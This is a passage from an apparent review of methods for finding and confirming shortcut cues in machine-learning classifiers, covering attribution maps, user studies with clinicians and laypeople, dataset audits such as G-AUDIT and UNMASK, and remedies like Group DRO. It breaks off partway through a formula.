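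The researchers advise computing attributions for images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class that the cue predicts. The example of the cow on neutral ground shows why the choice of image matters, and the Grad-CAM example shows why the choice of class does. But an engineer can follow this advice only after guessing the cue. A version of TCAV called ACE cuts images into segments and treats these as concepts, so nobody has to name them. When Adebayo and colleagues tried it, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

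### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Similarity scores can't measure how people would interpret an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues therefore asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, about possible unintended cues. In a control condition, participants saw predictions but no explanations. The table gives the median ratings.

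| | Sound, not informed | Faulty, not informed | Sound, informed | Faulty, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Uninformed participants didn't firmly reject the faulty classifier, whichever kind of explanation they saw. A rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company might well go ahead with a product its reviewers neither recommended nor opposed. Among the informed participants, only those who saw TCAV results gave the faulty classifier a median rating below the middle. The warning alone didn't help, since informed participants who saw no explanations rated the faulty classifier higher than the sound one.

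These results are slightly more favourable to explanations than the study's title suggests. All three kinds of explanation lowered the uninformed participants' median rating of the faulty classifier from 4 to 3, a statistically significant drop in each case. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the sound classifier kept its rating of 4, so participants became more doubtful of the faulty classifier specifically. With influential training images, the sound classifier also fell to 3, which looks more like general distrust.

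Explanations had a larger effect in the wolf and husky experiment than in the dog study, but only the dog study had a control group, which makes its smaller effect more believable. However, its participants were not choosing a medical product, and half of them had never trained a model. Engineers with more time, more images and access to the network might do better.

### A program that recognises faulty networks by their explanations

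The explanations may contain more evidence than people can see in them. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected that the 2022 study's measures were hard to interpret and couldn't be used to compare different kinds of explanation. They created two sets of artificial heat maps, one ideal and one pure noise, for simple drawings of hearts and ovals with a stripe as the cue. On the measure for a known cue, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965. The other two measures barely separated them either.

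This warning about the similarity index is fair, but it may not apply equally to the X-rays. When Adebayo and colleagues checked two images of random noise, the similarity was below 0.001. So the high score for noise may have come from the simple drawings, or from how Cardozo and colleagues calculated the index.

Their alternative is to train a second classifier to tell faulty networks from sound ones using only the explanations. For each planted cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each kind, using new images. The score is its accuracy, so 0.5 means the explanations did not help it. Even ideal heat maps scored only 0.82, because by design they were the same for faulty and sound networks when the image had no cue and came from an unaffected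 class.

| Images | Cue | Integrated Gradients | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | Square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| | Stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| | Noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3D shapes | Square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| | Stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| | Noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Every explanation method scored above 0.5. For the 3D shapes, the second classifier could recognise a faulty network from its heat maps at least 98% of the time, even when the image came from an unaffected class and had no cue. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that would alert a person to the fault. The faulty and sound networks had learned from different training sets, so the second classifier may also have detected other effects of that difference.

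These results show that explanations contain evidence of a fault, but not that an engineer could find an unknown cue in them. The second classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had labelled as faulty or sound. To build such a collection, an engineer would already have to know which cue to plant. The researchers also trained a separate classifier for each cue, so the experiment doesn't show whether a classifier trained to detect reliance on a stripe would also detect reliance on a tag. The images were also very simple, and the results varied a lot between the two datasets.

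### A watermark that predicted nothing

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, examined false alarms more closely. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and made three training sets that differed only in which photographs had a translucent watermark. In the confounded set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced set, half of each did, so the watermark didn't predict the animal. The third set had no watermarks. The researchers trained convolutional networks on each set and tested every network on all three kinds of data. The table gives the AUC.

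| Training set | Confounded test data | Balanced test data | No watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

A classifier that used only the watermark would have an AUC of 0.80 on the confounded test data, by the formula from the pneumonia case. The networks trained on the confounded set scored 0.92, so they had also learned something about cats and dogs. But their AUC fell to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal, which shows that they relied on it. The networks trained on the balanced set did about equally well on all the test data.

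If attributions showed what a network had learned, the watermark would stand out much more in the first group's maps than in the second's. To check this, Clark and colleagues divided the average pixel attribution in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. They used five methods, including Integrated Gradients, a version of SHAP and two versions of LRP. The ratio was about 1 for images without a watermark. Adding the watermark to the same images raised it to about 2, whichever set the network had learned from.

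The researchers then calculated R², the share of the variation in this ratio that a given factor explains. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67%, depending on the method. The choice of training set, confounded or balanced, explained 2% or 3%. The training set's effect was in the right direction and statistically significant, but far too small to help someone looking at a map.

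Including the networks trained without watermarks raises the share explained by the training set to between 8% and 31%. This doesn't help find shortcuts, because attribution to the watermark was highest in those networks. Their maps weren't necessarily wrong, however. Adding watermarks lowered their AUC from 0.90 to 0.87 on the balanced data, so the unfamiliar lines did affect their output. An attribution can correctly show that a mark influences a decision even when the network has learned no shortcut.

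The watermark's pixels may also be useful to a network trained on the balanced set. If the watermark brightens a patch of fur by 0.2, the network has to subtract about 0.2 to recover the fur's real brightness, and it can estimate that amount from the watermark around the patch. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor*. It doesn't indicate whether the animal is a cat or a dog, but it helps the network interpret other features that do. Clark and colleagues point out that an attribution alone can't distinguish this harmless use from a shortcut, and that an engineer who tried to correct it might make the network worse.

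Another experiment suggests that much of the attribution came from the brightness of the pixels. The researchers reversed the encoding, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The photographs looked the same and the networks classified them about equally well, but SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermark less attribution than the same area without it. This can happen even in a linear classifier with a baseline of zero. If a watermark raises a pixel from 0.5 to 0.8, the pixel's attribution grows from 0.5w to 0.8w, where w is the weight. With the reversed encoding, the watermark lowers the pixel from 0.5 to 0.2, and the attribution shrinks to 0.2w if the weight has the same size. Deconvolution, a gradient method related to Guided Backpropagation, and the other version of LRP still highlighted the watermark, so they seem to respond more to its edges.

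Clark and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the lightness of whole images. They trained networks to tell animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animals and lightening half of the vehicles. The AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class, so these networks relied heavily on the cue. For four of the five methods, attribution to lightness mostly followed the test image's brightness. The fifth, deconvolution, attributed more to lightness in both darkened and lightened images, but only for the networks that had learned to use lightness as a cue.

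The study tested only one common type of network with default settings, and it didn't include LIME or Grad-CAM. It also ignored the sign of each attribution and used only the size. In the 2018 sanity checks, the signs of Integrated Gradients changed almost immediately when the weights became random, while the sizes stayed similar. A measure that kept the signs might have separated the networks better, for example by checking whether the watermark consistently counted towards "dog". But many people look at maps without signs, and the results apply directly to those maps.

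### What remains of the horse tag

Clark and colleagues chose a watermark because of the horse photographs, in which an LRP map highlighted a source tag that nobody had noticed. They argue that the map may have highlighted the tag because it was conspicuous, and that it could have been a coincidence that the tag was also a cue. Their own networks that ignored the watermark would have produced similar maps.

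The researchers removed and added tags to confirm that the horse classifier used the tag, and the new results don't affect those tests. The results do weaken the claim that the map had shown what the classifier had learned, because a map that highlights any bright tag would have led the researchers to the same tests.

The original study also contains some evidence against this explanation. Its deep network barely used the tag, and the network's maps marked the horse and rider instead. If the maps depended only on the photograph, the two classifiers should have had similar maps. The comparison is imperfect because the classifiers worked very differently and the researchers adapted the rules of LRP to each. Still, it suggests that the maps depended partly on the classifier, as do the small differences that Clark and colleagues found.

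A map that responds mainly to conspicuous features could still help find cues, as it did with the horse photographs. An engineer who tests whether the network uses a highlighted tag loses little if it doesn't, but may reject a sound network by taking the map as proof. Such a map will not reveal a cue like blur or lightness, because these have no outline.

### Pooling the evidence over a dataset

Small differences that nobody could see in one map may become clear over a thousand. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, describe a method called OSCAR that pools maps to test whether a network relies on an attribute such as a patient's sex. Besides the network under test, it needs a reference network trained for the same task on data in which the attribute and the label are roughly unrelated, and another network trained to recognise the attribute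 itself. It then works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution map for every test image with each of the three networks.
2. Divide the maps into regions, such as the squares of a grid, and rank the regions in each map by their average attribution.
3. Take the median rank of each region over all the test images, which gives one ranking per network.
4. Measure how far the tested network's ranking agrees with the attribute network's, after removing what each has in common with the reference network.

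The last step uses a partial correlation,

ρ = (r_TA − r_TR × r_AR) / √((1 − r_TR²)(1 − r_AR²))

where r is the ordinary correlation between two rankings, and T, A and R stand for the tested, attribute and reference networks. Suppose the tested network's ranking has a correlation of 0.8 with the attribute network's and 0.5 with the reference network's, and that the other two have a correlation of 0.4. The partial correlation is then 0.6/0.79, or about 0.76. Little of the agreement between the tested and attribute networks can come from the regions that any network would use for this task.

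Achara and colleagues tested the method on face photographs (hair colour, with gender as the cue), chest X-rays (fluid around the lungs, with sex as the cue) and brain scans (Alzheimer's disease, with sex as the cue). For the faces and X-rays, they trained the tested networks on 10,000 images with 25 in each minority group. The partial correlations for the three datasets ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As the researchers added minority images, worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell, to around zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces.

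The method also separates networks that use an attribute from those that merely contain information about it. A simple classifier could recognise gender from the activations of the balanced face network with an AUC of 0.97, nearly the same as the 0.98 for the skewed network, but worst-group accuracy and the partial correlation did distinguish the two networks.

OSCAR may be less vulnerable to conspicuous marks than a single map, because it compares three networks on the same images. If a bright tag raised the rank of its region equally in all three, the partial correlation would remove most of the effect. OSCAR also mainly used Grad-CAM, which passed the 2018 sanity checks. A further experiment supports the locations it found in the faces. When the researchers reduced the weight of the marked regions in one network and raised that of regions linked to the task, worst-group accuracy increased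 from 21% to 75%. With shuffled maps, it stayed at 21% on average. For the X-rays, one network improved slightly and the other got slightly worse, perhaps because neither the disease nor the cue has a fixed location in those images.

OSCAR can only test for a cue that someone already suspects. Someone has to name the attribute, label the images for it and train two more networks. OSCAR then tests whether the original network relies on that attribute and shows where, even when people can't see the attribute in the image. The images must also line up, so that a given region shows the same part of the body in each. Brain scans and cropped faces can be lined up this way, but not photographs of cows taken from different distances. A cue that the network uses for only a small group of patients may also disappear in the median.

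SpRAy, which sorts one network's maps into groups, is better suited to finding unsuspected cues because it needs no list of candidates. But if LRP maps highlight conspicuous marks whether or not the network relies on them, as the watermark results suggest, photographs with a source tag could form their own group even for a network that ignores the tag. Each group therefore needs a follow-up test of whether the network relies on the highlighted feature.

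Tracing decisions to training images could also reveal a pattern, since a person might notice that several influential images have the same tag. Training Feature Attribution, the method of Bacha and George, also marks which part of a training image matters, so the person wouldn't have to guess what the images have in common. But these methods rank training images by their influence on the decision about a particular test image. Experiments by Adebayo and colleagues with influence functions suggest that the test image has to contain the cue, and an engineer who doesn't know the cue can ensure this only by examining many varied images. A hospital that leaves this work to the manufacturer would also have to trust the result, because people can deliberately falsify explanations.

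## Do explanations keep people from trusting a faulty classifier?

An explanation that marks the right pixels helps only if the person who sees it draws the right conclusion and acts on it. The 200 participants in the dog study only had to say whether they would recommend a classifier. A doctor has to diagnose a patient, and may follow a classifier's bad advice despite doubting the classifier in general.

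### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

US regulators had hoped that explanations would help clinicians catch a model's errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting obstruction of the airways) was to be the cause.

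The clinicians judged two cases on their own and six with a model's predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six cases, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations of the predictions.

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers had trained a network to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. The explanations were heat maps drawn over the X-ray. For this model they highlighted bones, whose density falls with age, instead of the lungs, so they showed the cue about as clearly as a heat map can.

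On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy lost, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. That interval includes a recovery of more than half the loss, so the trial doesn't prove that heat maps are useless. But accuracy with the standard model was also 1.5 points higher with heat maps than without. If the maps had helped clinicians tell a bad reason from a good one, they should have made a much bigger difference with the biased model.

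Sarah Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. A highlighted collarbone shows that the model used the collarbone. The clinician still has to work out that this makes the prediction worthless, and then ignore a number already on the screen. A clinician who does all this is left with their unaided judgement, which is wrong in about a quarter of cases.

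The setting was also artificial. The clinicians had no patient to examine, and each saw at most three biased predictions, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. Someone who worked with the same model for months might become suspicious or stop looking at the maps.

### Wrong advice and experience

Experienced professionals resist wrong advice better than beginners do, but still not well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

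| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience helped only when it was wrong. The review doesn't mention explanations in its description of the experiment, so the results show how strongly bad advice influences people, but not whether a heat map would reduce that influence.

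Clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to whether a decision-support tool is right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians who used such a tool were right 62.5% of the time when it suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, but their confidence did not depend on whether the tool was right. They felt slightly more confident with the tool than without it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058).

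Most tests of explanations with professionals differ in that the model usually gives good advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and it could come from practice, because the surgeons went through the three conditions in that order. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%), including this one, as having a low risk of bias.

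*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, cites a more encouraging study, which varied whether a decision-support system's recommendation was correct. Clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. However, a combined score can rise just because people accept more of the correct advice, without rejecting more of the incorrect advice. In 3 of the 11 studies that the review groups with this one, clinicians sometimes relied too much on the system, particularly when the explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

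### A model with nothing to hide

A heat map may fail because it leaves too much for the clinician to work out. Rudin's alternative, a model people can read directly, doesn't have that problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether such a model helps people notice its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression model. Both groups saw the same predictions, but only one also saw the model's coefficients.

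The model added $350,000 to its predicted price for every bathroom. The two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment therefore raised the prediction by $700,000, far more than they would be worth to a buyer. The researchers measured how far people departed from this inflated prediction.

| Experiment | Participants | Main feature | Effect of seeing the coefficients on correcting the error |
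|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No clear effect |
| 4 | 800 | No warning about unusual apartments | Harmful |
| | | Warning about unusual apartments | No clear effect |

Participants who saw the coefficients of a two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. They did not follow its estimates more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their own. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the model's workings corrected its inflated price estimate less than people who couldn't.

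Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload was the cause. People busy with the coefficients may not have noticed the odd number of bathrooms. In the first two experiments, participants also had to guess the model's output before giving their own estimate. Those who understood the model guessed a high price and may then have kept their own estimate close to it. The harm remained in the fourth experiment, which left out this guess, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

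The results fit the idea of overload, but the experiments did not measure attention directly. People made better estimates when they were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked to take this into account. With the warning, seeing the coefficients made no clear difference. The participants were laypeople using one simple model, so doctors who know a model well might react differently. But the result rules out the assumption that an accurate view of a model's workings can only help.

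### Where the classifier looked, and what it saw there

Heat maps have helped people work out a classifier's rule in experiments. Fel (2024) summarises a set of these experiments in his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, and Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) describe them in detail in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. The team collected data from 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed screening.

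Each participant studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images, and did this three times. Some participants saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests, so a map could not simply give away the answer. A control group saw maps of what catches the eye in a picture, computed without the classifier. There were three tasks:

- **Wolves and huskies.** The classifier relied on the background, as in the wolf-and-snow experiment.
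- **Leaves.** The classifier separated two plant families whose leaves can't be told apart by their outline.
- **Foxes.** A network trained on ImageNet often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

The classifier was wrong about half of the wolves and foxes, so a participant who just named the animal correctly would match the classifier only half the time. The table gives average accuracy over the three tests.

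| Maps shown while studying | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion (hiding parts of the image) | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
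| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave statistically significant improvements for the wolves, as did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients for the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. The wolf result is stronger evidence than the original wolf-and-snow experiment because each condition had different participants and a control group saw uninformative maps.

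Colin and colleagues tested whether the maps failed on the foxes because they were not faithful to the network. They measured faithfulness by how quickly the network's score fell as they removed the pixels that a map ranked highest. Faithfulness did not predict which maps helped people, and if anything, the more faithful maps were slightly less useful. The complexity of the maps, estimated from how well they compressed as image files, did not explain the failure either.

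Usefulness did correlate strongly with how different the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. As Rudin had objected, a heat map shows where the evidence is but not what the network found there. If the map marks the background, participants can see that one picture has snow and another has grass, but if it marks the ears of two similar foxes, they still don't know whether the ears' length, shape or colour mattered.

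This account is plausible, but it rests on a correlation across only three tasks. Unlike the wolves, the foxes also had no simple, known cue for participants to discover. Even methods that describe what the network found may not be enough. Colin and colleagues cite a study by Sixt and colleagues in which neither concept-based nor counterfactual explanations helped people identify the features that biased a model. Fel nevertheless pursues this approach with CRAFT, which automatically extracts the concepts a network uses and estimates how much each one matters.

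### Explanations that people like

Because people's decisions are hard to test, many studies ask them to rate explanations instead. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The maps came from networks trained in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training (which uses images altered to mislead the network), and adversarial training combined with a filter that smooths the network's internal feature maps. The students rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it was enough to understand the network's decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

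The table shows their ratings alongside each network's accuracy on unaltered test images from the survey's two datasets, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
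| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

The students gave the lowest trust ratings to the maps of the most accurate networks. Their ratings may still have been reasonable, because they saw only the maps, not accuracy figures, and the ordinary networks did far worse on images altered to cause errors. But anyone who used these ratings to choose a classifier for normal images would have picked one that made about twice as many mistakes.

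The students criticised the ordinary maps as too noisy and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object better, which suggests that they based their ratings on these qualities. But a map can match the object merely by tracing its outline, as some maps of randomised networks did. The trust rating rose by more than a point, but the ordinary and smoothed networks differed little on a standard measure of faithfulness for both datasets (0.22 against 0.23, and 0.20 against 0.24).

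To learn how people perceive the maps, Bhusal and colleagues sensibly asked students to rate them, but the students made no decisions that could be right or wrong. Neither did the 97 clinicians who found Grad-CAM maps understandable and trustworthy in a survey covered by *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* In the first apartment experiment, people said they were more confident in the simple, visible model than in the complex black box, yet they followed both equally closely. What people say about an explanation may therefore not predict their behaviour.

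### Why the results conflict

The task seems to explain most of the disagreement. In the wolf and husky task, participants only had to study the classifier, and they saw it make many recognisable mistakes. The clinicians had to diagnose a patient without knowing the right answer, and would have had to notice the fault while doing so. The apartment experiments support this explanation particularly well because the same people did both kinds of task with the same model, so differences in participants or models can't account for the results. The people who were best at predicting the two-feature model's output were worse at correcting its error than people who saw only its predictions.

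Users' expertise explains less about when explanations help. Laypeople learned to predict the outputs of a classifier that relied on the background, while heat maps did not clearly protect clinicians from a biased model. Experience did help the radiologists, perhaps because they had firmer opinions of their own to weigh against the model's suggestion. But experience reading mammograms doesn't necessarily teach someone to read a heat map.

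A warning can help, depending on what it refers to. The message about bathrooms pointed to the feature that had misled the model and appeared in the case where it mattered. The general warning in the dog study did not help people who saw no explanations. A hospital can give a specific warning only about a cue it already knows. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases, but this would not have helped with the biased pneumonia model, because patients over 80 are common in hospitals.

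How helpful explanations appear also depends on what a study measures. People can prefer a map, or learn from it to predict a classifier's output, without making better decisions. In the wolf-and-snow experiment, participants never had to judge a new animal while seeing the classifier's answer. The clinicians' trial measured correct diagnoses, the outcome closest to what matters for patients, and found the least benefit.

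Seeing the model's coefficients was more useful to the researchers who designed the apartment experiments than to their participants. The researchers saw that the model overvalued bathrooms and used this to construct apartments whose prices it would get badly wrong. Unlike the participants, they were looking for a fault, had time to look, and didn't have to estimate a price.

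## How can a suspected cue be confirmed and removed?

An engineer who suspects a cue can construct inputs to test it, like the researchers who constructed misleading apartments. The engineer changes the cue, leaves the rest of the input alone and checks whether the answer changes. The engineer may have come to suspect the cue because of an explanation, but the test doesn't require one.

### Changing the cue

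Cutting the source tag out of horse photographs was a test of this kind. But the cut also leaves a gap, and a network may react to the gap because no training picture had one. A simple control is to cut a patch of the same size out of another part of the picture and compare the two effects.

Rubio and colleagues worked out when such a test is conclusive for detectors of computer-generated speech. A fake recording contains traces of the synthesis itself, which the detector is meant to use, and by-products of how a particular program prepares its output, such as the length of the silence before the speech. The researchers define a detector as relying on a shortcut if both the by-products correlate with the label in the training data and the detector's internal values depend on the by-products even when the traces of synthesis stay the same.

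Adding silence is a better test of whether a detector relies on a suspected cue than measuring its accuracy on new recordings. Added silence changes a by-product and leaves the speech intact, whereas accuracy may drop on new recordings just because they are harder to analyse. Changes to the frequencies are harder to interpret. One such change raised a detector's error measure 34-fold, but it may also have removed traces of synthesis.

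These ratios can be misleading because they depend on the detector's initial error. One way of adding silence or noise to the fake recordings raised one detector's error measure about 65-fold, from 0.004 to about 0.26, but another's only 2.4-fold, from 0.109 to about the same value.

### Comparing groups and hospitals

Some cues, such as microsatellite instability in a tumour, can't be edited, so the pathology study that Warwick announced compared groups of patients instead. The most informative group is the minority in which the cue points to the wrong class, such as the camels on grass. *UNMASK* compares how often a classifier predicts that class in this group with how often it does so when the cue is absent. In the set of 1,000 cows and camels, the ground rule classifies 100% of the camels on grass as cows, and 0% of the camels on sand. The animal rule classifies 5% of the camels as cows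 on either ground.

This group is usually small. If a classifier mistook 3 of 10 camels on grass for cows, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 65%. The camels on grass may also differ from the others in some unrecorded way, for example because most of them live in zoos. Comparing groups therefore gives weaker evidence than editing the cue, but it uses real images.

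External validation tests whether the classifier works somewhere else, not whether it relies on a particular cue. It can still help confirm a cue if the engineers divide the new images into the same groups as the old ones, because they can then tell whether accuracy fell because the cue no longer predicts the label or because the new images are harder.

### Ranking suspects before training

All these tests require a suspect. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe a way to rank suspects before anyone trains a classifier. Their procedure, G-AUDIT, was developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. For each attribute in a dataset's records, such as the patient's age or the size of the image, it measures two quantities:

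- **Utility** is how much the attribute A reveals about the label Y. It is the mutual information H(Y) − H(Y|A), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. The researchers adjust it for chance.
- **Detectability** is how well a network can recover the attribute from the input. The researchers train a network to predict the attribute and calculate the mutual information between its predictions and the true values.

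An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores high on both. For a yes/no cue and two equally common classes, the utility before any adjustment is 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of cases in which the cue agrees with the label. The ground behind the cows and camels agrees with the label in 98% of cases, so its utility is 0.86. A cue that agrees in only 63% of cases has a utility of about 0.05.

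Detectability could be misleading if the network predicted the attribute from the disease. If one clinic treats mostly melanomas, for example, a network could often identify the clinic just by recognising melanoma. Drenkow and colleagues prevent this by training separate networks on the malignant and the benign images. They don't separate the data this way when the input causes the label, as when a patient's condition leads to death. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease, so separating the data would create a correlation between wounds and disease where none existed.

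The researchers applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

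The year and the original size of the image were the main suspected cues. The researchers had resized all the images to the same format, so the network must have inferred the original size from something else, probably the look of images from a particular camera or clinic. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but did not help predict the label in this dataset.

To estimate how much harm such a cue could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial cue that was always visible and varied its utility. They trained classifiers on these images and tested them on images where the cue always pointed to the wrong class. When the cue had the same utility as the year or the image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2, a large loss for such a weak correlation. A complete reversal is unlikely in practice, and the researchers present the figure as an approximate upper bound.

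They also audited the records of 34,386 intensive care patients, with death as the label. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. A missing test, like a chest drain, can reflect a doctor's decision.

G-AUDIT covers only attributes that someone has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues write that it would have detected the chest drains automatically, but this would have required a record of which patients had one. A high score also doesn't show that a trained classifier uses the attribute, or that using it would be wrong, since a real sign of disease is both useful and detectable, so an expert still has to judge each attribute. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced the same two measures for medical images, checked its ranking against hundreds of trained models and reports that it reliably identified nearly imperceptible artefacts.

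### Suspects written as code

Texts often come with few records, but a program can search them for patterns of words. *UNMASK* uses this to automate both the search for cues and their confirmation:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A program keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
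3. The program checks whether the classifier gives the pattern's label unusually often when that label is wrong, as in the test with camels on grass.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.

A pattern counts as confirmed if rewriting texts to remove it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label significantly and by more than a set minimum. In a manual check of 100 rewritten texts, 94 still had the same correct answer.

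For natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence implies another, the search produced ten patterns, including the known cues of overlapping words and negation. The tests confirmed nine of the ten for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining. Neither model depended on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, even though it had an odds ratio of 10 with its label.

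The method confirmed no patterns for film review classifiers, although words of praise correlated strongly with positive labels. The study treats this as a successful control, because such words are part of what the task measures. The result would also be expected if the classifier used many words at once. If an edit removes "excellent" and the review stays positive, other words still support the right answer. The test therefore shows that the classifier can do without the word, but the classifier may still use it when it is present.

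This method misses cues such as topic and writing style, which are hard to express in a line of code. The language model also removes several patterns in one edit when they occur together, so the measured effect may be larger than that of any single pattern.

### How the corrections work

Once tests have confirmed a cue, the obvious remedy is to collect more examples that contradict it, such as photos of cows on sand. If the existing examples are labelled for the cue, engineers can also balance the training data so that each combination of class and cue appears equally often. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that this simple method competes well with more elaborate ones.

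Without such labels, one can select the examples that a network finds difficult, many of which contradict the cue. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested this approach with five measures of difficulty and five selection rules on ten datasets with known cues. Some selections weakened the correlation between cue and label, but this did not reliably make the resulting classifiers more robust.

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO), the method of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, changes what the training minimises. Instead of the average loss over all examples, it minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

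min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

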